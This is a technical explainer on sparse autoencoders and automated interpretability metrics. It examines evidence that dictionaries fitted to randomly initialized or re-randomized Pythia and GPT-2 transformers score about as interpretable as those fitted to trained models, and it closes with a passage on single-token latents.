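# Interpretable dictionary features in randomly initialized and untrained models

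## Sparse autoencoders, their scores and the idea of a null model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers fit to the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts, called latents, often seem to match concepts. For example, one fires on feminine pronouns and another on words for returning or retreating. The usual inference is that the language model learned these concepts during training and that the autoencoder has found them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the resulting latents often scored about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. How much this weakens the inference depends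 on what the scores measure and on what a comparison with an untrained network can establish.

### Activations and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token (the token's embedding) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update at every token position, partly by moving information between positions (attention) and partly by processing each position on its own (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and adds the update to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a probability for every token that might come next. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The weights are the stored numbers that determine the updates. They start out random, and training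 adjusts them to improve the predictions.

Reading activations one coordinate, or neuron, at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions in activation space, one for each feature. This can work because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most text, so they rarely interfere with each other.

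For example, three features can be represented in a plane by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only feature A is present, with strength 1, the activation vector is A's direction, and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the strengths of all three features exactly from the vector's two coordinates. If A and B are both present with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same method identifies the right pair but at half strength. If all three are present with strength 1, the vectors cancel and every dot product is zero, so the method detects no features.

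### The autoencoder

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. An SAE is a way of searching for them. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the basic version takes an activation vector x of d numbers and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The top line is the encoder. It takes the dot product of the (shifted) activation vector with each of n directions, adds a bias, and sets negative results to zero, just as in the plane. The resulting list z holds the activations of the n latents. The decoder then rebuilds the input as a weighted sum: each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction, and z supplies the weights. Training minimises

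L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the right-hand term penalises the total activation of the latents, and λ sets the trade between them. Without the penalty the autoencoder could use all its latents at once and the result would be no easier to read than the neurons were.

The penalty has a side effect, which is that it pushes every active latent towards zero as well as switching most of them off. Gao and colleagues therefore use a TopK encoder,

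z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)),

which keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and k, the sparsity, is simply the number of latents that may be active at a token. The other main setting is the expansion factor, n divided by d. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 512 MLP neurons with expansion factors from 1 (512 latents) to 256 (131,072 latents). Heap and colleagues mostly use an expansion factor of 64 and k = 32. On a residual stream of 512 numbers that would mean 32,768 latents, of which 32, or one in 1,024, are active at any token.

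This loss depends only on activations. Bricken and colleagues note that the fitting doesn't use a direction's effect on the model's output, and they count this as an advantage because researchers can then use those effects as a later check. But nothing in the loss indicates whether the activations came from a network that had learned anything. A low loss is also weak evidence of structure. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, "while being completely structure-less and uninteresting". Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. But they hope a good decomposition will let researchers demonstrate that a network has learned certain properties of the data, and random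 networks cast doubt on that use.

### From a latent to a score

Labeling tens of thousands of latents by hand is impractical, so researchers use language models to label them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 and then score its own explanations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the procedure to SAE latents and made it much cheaper. Heap and colleagues build on this version.

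Automated interpretation begins with running the language model and the SAE over a large body of text (10 million tokens for Paulo and colleagues) and recording where each latent fires. For each latent, an explainer model then receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with delimiters around the tokens that activate the latent and a note of how strongly it fires on them, and writes a short description of the common pattern. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations are specific but miss weaker cases, while those based on the whole range of activations tend to be too broad.

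The description then has to earn a score on other passages, and there are three main ways of giving it one.

In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, a language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the latent will fire on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulation with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $3,600 per 100,000 latents, even in the cheaper of two variants, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Vague descriptions can also score well. EleutherAI, the research group behind the cheaper pipeline, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "stop" would cover every true case and many false ones, but predictions based on it could still correlate well with the true activations.

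Detection uses the description as a classifier. Given the description and a whole passage, the scoring model predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage. To test pipeline settings, Paulo and colleagues use 100 passages where the latent fires, ten from each decile of the activation distribution, and 100 where it does not.

In fuzzing, the scoring model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. In EleutherAI's early version, five of every seven passages had correct marks, and the other two had marks on randomly chosen tokens where the latent was inactive. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes fuzzing as a stricter variant of detection, because the match has to hold at the active tokens. But fuzzing can be less strict about context. Paulo and colleagues observe that a description that names the right tokens but ignores their surroundings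 can still do well on fuzzing, and tends to do worse on detection, especially when the tokens are common.

Researchers usually summarize a fuzzing or detection test with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, an invented latent fires on "stop" only after a negation, but its description is "the word 'stop'", which is too broad. The scoring model might rate eight passages for detection as follows.

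| Passage | Does the latent fire? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "don't stop now" | yes | 0.95 |
| "she can't stop laughing" | yes | 0.90 |
| "they won't stop calling" | yes | 0.85 |
| a garbled chat log with "dont stop" | yes | 0.60 |
| a traffic report with "came to a halt" | no | 0.70 |
| a recipe | no | 0.10 |
| a tax form | no | 0.05 |
| a list of football results | no | 0.02 |

There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a positive and a negative. The positives rated 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 each beat all four negatives, and the chat log beats three, losing only to the traffic report. That makes 15 of 16, an AUROC of 0.94. (If the scoring model answers only yes or no, ties count half and the AUROC reduces to the average of two rates, the share of positives it accepts and the share of negatives it rejects. With a cut at 0.5 the invented latent would get (4/4 + 3/4)/2, or 0.875.)

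So a description that is plainly wrong about when the latent fires gets an AUROC of 0.94. If we keep the recipe as one negative and replace the other three with passages about a bus stop, a stop sign and a request to stop the car, rated 0.92, 0.88 and 0.86, the four positives outrank 4, 3, 1 and 1 of the negatives. That is 9 of 16 comparisons, so the AUROC falls to 0.56, even though the latent and the description are the same. Random negatives are still common practice (*Semantic Regexes* uses 50 random passages and 50 positive ones), though EleutherAI concedes that they are a weak test of precision. For any latent tied to a particular word, a description needs to do little more than name the word to score well, because random passages seldom contain it.

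The scores still have some value. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions, the human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. But people who rate a description against sample passages are also judging whether it fits where the latent fires, so their agreement with the scores cannot show that the latent does anything in the model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested two things separately for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL: whether a neuron fires on all and only the text that refers to the concept, and whether it causally carries the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little causal effect. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) claims that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in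 the scores, which makes scores from different pipelines hard to compare. A comparison between trained and random networks avoids this problem if it uses the same pipeline for both.

### Scores for reconstructions and directions

Auto-interpretability scores concern single latents. Other measures concern the dictionary as a whole, and the most common of these is explained variance:

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

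Here x̄ is the mean activation vector and the sums run over tokens. The score measures the SAE's squared error relative to the variance of the activations, regardless of what produced that variance. An autoencoder that always outputs the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 50 and the SAE gives 10, the explained variance is 0.8.

Loss recovered brings in the language model's predictions. One runs the model three times on the same text: untouched, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, and with zeros in their place. Each run has a cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the true next token. Then

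loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

With losses of 3.0 for the original, 3.3 for the reconstruction and 12.0 for zeros, the score is 8.7/9.0, or 97%. Heap and colleagues describe their score in words as the increase in loss from the reconstruction divided by the increase from zeros, which gives the complementary fraction, 0.3/9.0, or 3%. A reader who takes this wording literally will mistake high scores in their plots for poor reconstructions.

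The 97% overstates the SAE's quality, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. Gao and colleagues report 98.2% on this measure for a 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4, but the model's loss with that autoencoder in place matched that of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The measure is not meaningful for a random network, whose predictions are very poor with or without the original activations. A reconstruction therefore has no predictive ability to recover, so Heap and colleagues say that the score makes sense only for the trained model.

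A last measure compares directions. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) from a set A to a set B takes each direction in A, finds its best cosine match in B, and averages:

MMCS(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ_a max_b cos(a, b)

The MMCS depends on the order in which the two sets are compared. Let A contain (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let B contain (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). From A to B, the best matches have cosines of 1 and 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.9. From B to A, they have cosines of 1, 0.8 and 0, so the MMCS is 0.6. Heap and colleagues use the measure on artificial data, where the true features are known, to check that an SAE recovers them. Random directions would score above 0 in such a check. Among n random directions in d dimensions, the best match for a given vector has a cosine of roughly √(2 ln n / d), which is about 0.2 for 32,768 latents in 512 dimensions.

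### Comparison with an untrained model

Most of these scores have a built-in baseline, such as 0.5 for AUROC and 0 for explained variance. An AUROC well above 0.5 shows that a description beats guessing, but the reason could lie in the text, the architecture, or something the model learned. Separating these explanations requires a null model, a comparison case that lacks the property the method is meant to detect. If that property is learned computation, an untrained network is the natural choice.

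Heap and colleagues take the idea from image recognition, where *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied it to saliency methods. A saliency method takes an image and a classifier and produces a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered for the classification. The simplest one uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. People had tended to judge these maps by eye, so a method seemed to work if its map for a picture of a bird highlighted the bird.

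Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps changed when they removed what the network had learned. In one version, they replaced the weights with random values one block at a time, from the top layer down, until the entire network was random. In another, they randomized only one layer. They also trained a new network on shuffled labels, which reached over 95% accuracy on its training set but did no better than chance on new images. The networks ranged from a small perceptron trained on handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs.

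Randomizing the weights substantially changed gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, however much of the network was randomized. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave intermediate results. The outline of the bird was still visible after many blocks were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, so the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. These methods multiply a quantity by the input image, so the image shows through even when that quantity is noise. The maps that changed least most resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no model. The maps had looked convincing because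 edges are often where the object is.

A saliency map that stays the same when the learned weights are gone cannot explain what the network learned. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, so a map that changes may still be wrong. A map that fails may still be meaningful because, as Adebayo and colleagues note, random networks already have non-trivial representations and an explanation that ignores the weights may still reflect the architecture. The result also depends on the choice of inputs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain and guided backpropagation passed.

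Researchers on language models had meanwhile encountered untrained networks through probing, in which one freezes a network and trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as part of speech, from its hidden states. High accuracy is taken as evidence that the network encodes the property. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) included random, untrained LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) as a baseline. With all the labelled data, classifiers on the untrained network reached about 94% on part-of-speech tags, against 97% for the best trained model, and 85% against 93% on a finer set of grammatical tags. With 1% of the labelled data, part-of-speech accuracy fell to about 75% for the untrained network, below the 82% achieved by giving each word its most frequent tag, while the best trained model still reached 95%. Classifiers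 also identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained networks than from any trained one. Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that a random network largely preserves the identity of its input words, and a classifier with enough examples can memorise which tags go with which words. The standard test, which used all the labelled data, had therefore hidden most of the difference between trained and untrained networks.

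Probing is in one respect a better precedent for SAEs than saliency is, because a probe, like an SAE, is fitted afresh to each network. A saliency method is fixed. Adebayo and colleagues applied it to the same image and two different networks and compared the maps pixel by pixel, so an unchanged map meant that the output did not depend on the weights. The SAE for a random transformer has its own encoder, decoder and latents, which may have nothing in common with those of the SAE for the trained one. If both average an AUROC of 0.8, two possibly quite different sets of latents are about equally easy to describe. The score alone is therefore no evidence of learning, but equal scores do not show that the latents are the same, or that the SAE is insensitive to the weights in the way Guided Backpropagation nearly was. Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that SAEs on trained models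 capture nothing beyond what they capture on random ones, and they found one difference with a simple measure of how many different tokens a latent fires on.

It would also be hard to check directly whether two dictionaries match. MMCS, the obvious measure, is poorly suited to this comparison because a trained model and a randomly initialized one do not share a coordinate system, so a direction in one model's residual stream has no natural counterpart in the other's. A fair comparison would have to use the text, checking which latents fire on the same tokens and whether they do so for the same reasons.

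## Experiments with dictionaries trained on randomized transformers

### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues checked their findings by fitting an SAE to a randomized version of their language model. The model had one layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons, and they had trained it on 100 billion tokens. They randomized it by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. This kept the distribution of weights the same, so any systematic difference between the two models' latents must come from the arrangement of weights that training produced.

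Many latents of the shuffled model fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as LaTeX or computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

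The automated score used a version of simulation. Claude predicted each latent's activations on 60 short passages from a description of the latent, and the score was the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual activations. This test was harder than one with only random passages for contrast, because 20 of the 60 passages contained the latent's strongest tokens in other contexts. A description that named the right word but ignored its context would often lose points. Yet the latents of the shuffled model had a higher median score than those of the trained one.

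The reason is that the shuffled model's latents fall into two groups, single-token latents and the rest. Bricken and colleagues counted a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its top activation range. Such latents were more common in the shuffled model, and they were also more consistent, firing on their token even in the weakest activation ranges. They are easy to describe correctly, because a latent that fires on "nature" wherever the word occurs will still match its description when the context is odd. The trained model has latents that fire on "the" mainly in mathematical prose, which are much harder to describe correctly. Among the other latents, the trained model scored higher, and the shuffled model scored about as badly as individual neurons.

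Two other measures favoured the trained model outright. In one, Claude used a latent's description to guess which next tokens the latent makes more likely. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's latents, 53% for its neurons and 50% for the shuffled model's latents. The shuffled model's result had to be at chance, because shuffled output weights bear no relation to what a latent responds to.

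The other was a human rating out of 14 for how confident, consistent and specific an interpretation was, with some points reserved for whether the latent's effects on the output fit the interpretation. Latents in the shuffled model get no points for their effects on the output, so they can score at most 11. Even a shuffled-model latent that fired on one word with perfect reliability would therefore score below the trained model's median of 12.

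Later accounts of this experiment disagree about whether its scores distinguished the two models. The human ratings and the output predictions did, but the automated score on activations was higher for the shuffled model. It was higher for the trained model only after Bricken and colleagues separated out the single-token latents. Since this automated score is the closest to what later pipelines compute, the 2023 appendix already contained a small version of the result that Heap and colleagues obtained in much larger models.

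### Five versions of each Pythia model

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the untrained weights. They studied models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the residual stream at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion model and every fourth layer of the largest, with one SAE per layer. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, an open text collection. They then drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model both to write descriptions of the latents and to judge those descriptions.

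The experiment compares each trained model with four other versions of it. In the two re-randomized versions, new weights come from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix they replace. Shuffling the trained weights would preserve more, because it also keeps any unusually large weights. One re-randomized version replaces everything, including the token embeddings, and the other keeps the trained embedding and unembedding matrices. The step-0 model is the published checkpoint from before training. The noise-embedding control is the trained model with its token embeddings replaced by Gaussian noise, drawn anew each time a token occurs.

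| Version | Does each token have one fixed vector? | Learned embedding geometry | Trained weight scale | Learned attention and MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | yes | no | yes | no |
| Step-0 | yes | no | no | no |
| Noise-embedding control | no | no | yes, except in the embeddings | yes |

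Embedding geometry here means how the token vectors are arranged relative to one another, such as related words having similar vectors. A random embedding matrix has no such arrangement, but it still gives the word "paper" the same vector every time it appears, so an SAE can assign a latent to that vector. This isn't possible in the control, where "paper" has a different vector at each occurrence.

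The control differs from the other three null models, the randomized versions, in that it keeps everything the layers learned and instead removes the information about which words are in the text. Heap and colleagues expected it to score at chance. That result would show that the pipeline does not give a description a high score just for being plausible, which is worth checking because Llama can always write something fluent about a set of passages. But it would not be evidence about learned computation, because the learned weights receive only noise as input.

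The design also omits a version with the learned layers and random but fixed token vectors. Comparing that version with the control would show what the fixed vectors contribute when the layers stay the same. The existing randomized versions differ from the control in both the layers and the embeddings.

### Auto-interpretability scores

The main result is that fuzzing scores for the trained and randomized models were close, while the control scored far lower. Heap and colleagues describe the same pattern for detection. Fuzzing and detection reward somewhat different descriptions, so the similarity is not specific to one task.

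They present most of these results as curves, but they also list fuzzing scores for individual latents of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers in every version of the model. Simple averages of those scores are as follows.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Layers 0–12 (8 latents) | Layers 16–28 (8 latents) | All 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
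| Re-randomized, embeddings included | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Noise-embedding control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The results in the right-hand column support the headline. Resampling every weight in a 6.9-billion-parameter model does not visibly change the average score, and keeping the learned embeddings does not raise it. Removing each token's fixed vector lowers the score to chance.

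In the other two columns, the trained model is ahead of all three randomized versions in the earlier layers and behind all three in the later layers. These differences roughly cancel, so its overall average is similar to theirs. In the two deepest layers sampled, its four latents average 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the twelve latents of the randomized versions.

Two latents per layer are too few to establish the exact size of the gap. But Heap and colleagues also remark that the trained version of this model seems to get worse in its later layers, and they base that on 100 latents per layer. So the score does seem to distinguish trained from random networks in the late layers of Pythia-6.9B, but the random networks score higher, and anyone who used the score to choose between models or layers would prefer the untrained ones.

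The trained model's late-layer latents score lower, probably because they fire on a wider range of tokens than the random models' latents do, which makes them harder to describe in a sentence. If so, the lower score reflects the latents' complexity and is weak evidence about whether they are real.

The pattern across layers also varies with model size. In the 70-million, 160-million and 410-million models, scores fall with depth across the versions, but Heap and colleagues see no overall decline in the 1-billion model. The trends become more consistent across layers as the models grow. Trained and randomized versions differ most in the smallest models, so the result is strongest in the larger ones, which are closer to the systems people want to interpret.

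Scores rise with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues speculate that this is related to SAE size. They fixed the expansion factor at 64, so models with wider residual streams get larger dictionaries, from 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M to 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. With more latents, each one has less of the input to cover and can be more specific.

A later experiment in the same paper, on a much smaller dictionary, counts against dictionary size as the main explanation. Size seemed plausible for the random networks because the smallest dictionary has fewer latents than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, while the largest has enough to give each token five of its own.

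The control scored about 0.5, as intended, but a latent whose description scores at chance may still follow a pattern that the description missed. All ten example passages printed for the control's two latents at layer 28 begin at the start of a document. Those latents may well respond to position, which replacing the embeddings does not remove. Their descriptions mention function words and punctuation instead, and they score 0.51 and 0.44.

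### Reconstruction scores

The versions ranked in broadly the same order on measures of SAE reconstruction quality. Explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions were often far lower in the control than in the other versions. The control's reconstruction errors also tended to grow from layer to layer, while those of the other versions shrank.

Heap and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise is hard to reconstruct because it is the least structured kind of data for a given mean and variance. This explains why the control does badly, but not why it gets worse with depth. They say they would expect the activations to become less Gaussian, and so easier to reconstruct, as they pass through the layers.

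Weight scale made more difference to these measures than to the descriptions. The two re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, especially in the total activation of the latents in the larger models. Heap and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights. Training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement, and this affects how quickly activations grow along the residual stream. The re-randomized versions have the trained model's weight scale by design, unlike the step-0 model.

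The untrained (step-0) checkpoint is the obvious baseline, and it has the advantage of being a real network from the training run. But if an SAE reconstructs the trained model's activations better than the checkpoint's, the cause could be either learned structure or larger weights. A re-randomized model, which keeps the mean and variance of the trained weights, rules out the second explanation. A shuffled model would do so more exactly because it keeps the full distribution of the weights.

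The reconstruction result is also less surprising than the result for descriptions. A random transformer's activations on real text have plenty of regularity because the same tokens recur, each with its own vector, and explained variance rises when the SAE captures regularity from any source.

Loss recovered gives no comparison here, since it is meaningful only for the trained versions, whose scores were in line with earlier work.

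### More data, more seeds and smaller dictionaries

Heap and colleagues also fitted SAEs on 1 billion tokens for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, to check whether 100 million tokens had been too few to find the complicated latents of a trained model. If so, both dictionaries might contain only the easy latents, which would hide a difference between the trained and randomized models. The results were qualitatively the same with more data, so a simple shortage of data is an unlikely explanation in those two models. The check did not cover the largest model. It also does not rule out that still more data would matter, since Bricken and colleagues used about 8 billion activation vectors for a model with one layer.

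They also trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only 1 million tokens. Explained variance and the loss score were much worse than with 1 billion tokens. Auto-interpretability scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and dropped sharply in deeper ones. These scores can therefore fall for reasons other than noise embeddings, such as a badly undertrained SAE, at least in the deeper layers.

The experiments on Pythia-160M varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128, which gives dictionaries of 12,288 to 98,304 latents, from well below the size of the vocabulary to well above it. They also tried both 16 and 32 active latents. Across these settings, the standard measures were stable and the versions of the model kept their relative order.

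The most revealing check used SAEs on Pythia-1B with an expansion factor of 2 and only 4 active latents. This reduced the dictionary from 131,072 latents to 4,096, and the number of latents used to reconstruct each token's activation vector from 32 to 4. As expected, explained variance and the loss score differed clearly from those of the standard SAEs, but the auto-interpretability scores were similar for both trained and randomized models.

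So a dictionary 32 times smaller looks about as interpretable as the full one, even though it misses much more of what is in the activations. This casts some doubt on the suggestion that scores rise with model size because the dictionaries are larger. It also means the average score is a poor guide to the quality of the dictionary, as well as to whether the network has been trained.

The interpretability score measures only whether a description predicts where a given latent fires, so a dictionary of a few thousand easily described latents can score well while leaving most of the network's activity unexplained. Explained variance detects this failure, so reporting both measures is better than reporting one. However, explained variance is about as high for random networks as for trained ones, and a random network with a full-sized dictionary does well on both measures.

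Heap and colleagues repeated the whole comparison with different random seeds only for Pythia-70M, using five seeds, probably because larger models need much more computing time. They estimate that each version of Pythia-70M, the smallest model, takes about one hour on a single high-end GPU, and each version of Pythia-6.9B, the largest, takes about 70 hours. Running five seeds for all five versions would therefore take about 25 hours for Pythia-70M and 1,750 hours for Pythia-6.9B. As a result, the best evidence about random variation comes from a model whose trained and randomized versions match least well.

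### What 100 latents can show

"Similar" is a loose word, and it's worth working out how loose. The 16 printed scores for a given version of Pythia-6.9B, leaving out the control, have a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the same spread holds for the 100 latents from one SAE, the standard error of their average is

0.11 / √100 = 0.011

and the standard error of the difference between two such averages is

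0.11 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.016.

A 95% confidence interval for the difference then extends about 0.03 to either side. If a trained model averages 0.86 and a randomized one 0.85, the data are compatible with anything from a 0.04 advantage for the trained model to a 0.02 advantage for the randomized one. A true difference of about 0.04 would be statistically significant roughly four times in five.

This precision is decent for the purpose. The trained model and the control differ by about 0.36, so 100 latents are enough to rule out that training accounts for a large part of that difference at a given layer, if the averages really are as close as they appear. The estimate is rough because the printed latents come from eight different layers, and the spread within a single layer may be smaller.

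The averages over 16 latents in the table above are much less precise, with a corresponding interval of about ±0.08. That easily covers the differences in the right-hand column, so the slightly higher overall scores of two randomized versions are not evidence that they do better than the trained model.

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. That requires an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter and then checks whether the data exclude anything larger. If the margin is 0.05, the usual version of the test requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. With 100 latents on each side, that interval extends about 0.026 either way, so the test would succeed only if the observed difference were below about 0.024. With 16 latents, the interval is wider than the margin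 allows, so the test could never succeed.

Heap and colleagues report no equivalence test. They describe the curves as similar without defining how close two curves must be to count as similar. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 might well have succeeded for most layers of the larger models, but that is a guess. Each layer would also need its own test. If the pattern in the printed latents is real, a test on the average over all layers of Pythia-6.9B could succeed even though the trained model was noticeably better at one end of the network and noticeably worse at the other.

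The 100 latents also all come from one SAE, which Heap and colleagues fitted once to one set of random weights. This adds uncertainty, because sampling more latents from that SAE would improve the estimate of its average but would not show how much the average changes with new random weights or a new SAE fit. Only the five seeds on Pythia-70M provide evidence about that variation.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs, partly by re-running them on a fixed SAE with different random seeds. Two of the measures were so unreliable at their standard settings that Chanin advises against using them, and the others were noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed. This is a reason to distrust small differences between SAEs, whether they favor trained or randomized models.

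Some of the similarity may also be a ceiling effect. Of the printed latents, 7 of 16 in the trained model and 23 of 48 in the randomized versions score 0.90 or more. If many latents of both kinds are easy enough to score near the maximum, the average can't distinguish the two sets even when one is far more interesting. A harder test with better-chosen negatives would spread the scores out, but Bricken and colleagues' result shows that the trained model would not necessarily score higher, since a pure single-token latent would pass that test too.

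Heap and colleagues often claim only that the randomized models score closer to the trained model than to the control, which is weaker than claiming equal scores. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained model averages 0.85 and the control 0.49, so any score above the midpoint of 0.67 is closer to the trained model's. A randomized model that scored 0.70 would satisfy the claim, even though its score would be about 40% of the way from the trained model's to the control's. A gap that large would mean that training strongly affects the score.

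The comparison also depends on the choice of control. The noise-embedding control is about as weak as a control can be, since its input contains no information about the words. Nearly any model that receives the actual text will be closer to the trained model than to this control. A more demanding control might keep some of the information, for example by giving each token a vector that is only partly consistent across occurrences. The randomized models might then have looked less close to the trained model.

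The printed scores suggest that the randomized models are closer to matching the trained model than to this worst case. The step-0 model's score covers about 96% of the distance from the control to the trained model, and the scores of the two re-randomized versions cover slightly more than 100%. These percentages are uncertain by about 20 points either way, but a loss of 40% would be hard to reconcile with them. The evidence therefore supports a stronger claim than "closer to trained than to control", at least for the largest model's average, but a weaker one than "equal".

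How much this matters depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. If networks without learned features regularly get high scores, a high score is not enough to show that a network has learned features. The random networks don't have to match the trained ones exactly, and a random network that scored 0.80 where the trained one scored 0.86 would support this conclusion nearly as well. The evidence for it is strong, because random networks score highly across five model sizes, three ways of randomizing the weights and two scoring tasks, and sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between averages of around 0.85 and chance.

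The claim in the paper's title, that the metrics do not distinguish trained from random transformers, is stronger. It is true only if the differences are small everywhere, and they probably aren't in the smallest models or in the late layers of the largest. In the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Heap and colleagues say only that the scores are similar "in many settings".

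### GPT-2 and other follow-up work

These experiments all used Pythia models, which share an architecture and a training corpus. Testing five model sizes cannot show whether the result depends on some detail of how Pythia initializes its weights or splits text into tokens.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests a different model family. It compares SAEs on a trained GPT-2 and a randomly initialized GPT-2, using the same SAE architecture and settings, and scores their latents by detection. The SAEs in its main experiments have 16,384 latents, 64 of which can be active at a token, so they are smaller than most of those on Pythia and twice as dense. The paper mainly examines whether latents reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed. The random model's latents again had high detection scores, but they did not reappear across seeds.

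This experiment replicates the finding that random networks can get high scores. It offers less support for the claim that the scores are equal, since the paper presents the comparison only as evidence that high scores "can occur" on a random model. But it makes a Pythia-specific explanation unlikely, because GPT-2 comes from a different developer, who trained it on different text, and the experiment used a different SAE configuration.

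SAEs on trained and random models can get matching scores without learning the same latents. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measures how similar different language models' sets of latents are. In an appendix responding to Heap and colleagues, it compares SAEs on the residual stream of the original Pythia-70M with SAEs on a randomized copy. Their similarity was small compared with what the paper finds between different trained models.

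The paper takes this as evidence that its similarity measure reflects what models compute and not just the sparsity of text. It attributes the small remaining similarity to simple latents that both dictionaries contain, such as those that fire on single tokens. The comparison covers only the smallest Pythia model, where the trained and randomized versions already differ most in their scores, so it would be worth repeating on a larger one. But the result is consistent with the shuffled one-layer model, in which the random network had many single-token latents and little else that was interpretable.

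## Latents that fire on a single token, and how to measure abstraction

### Examples from the randomized models

Heap and colleagues print a sample of latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, each with the three passages on which it fires most strongly and Llama's description of it. Four latents from the randomized versions follow.

| Version and layer | Token | Where the token occurs | Llama's description, shortened |
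|---|---|---|---|
| Step-0, layer 12 | "trainers" | tennis coaches, medical training equipment, Asics shoes | people who train others, units of measurement, acronyms for standards or technologies |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept, layer 12 | "small" | small dogs, a gadget, the small version of a product | adjectives of size, or nouns for things described by their size |
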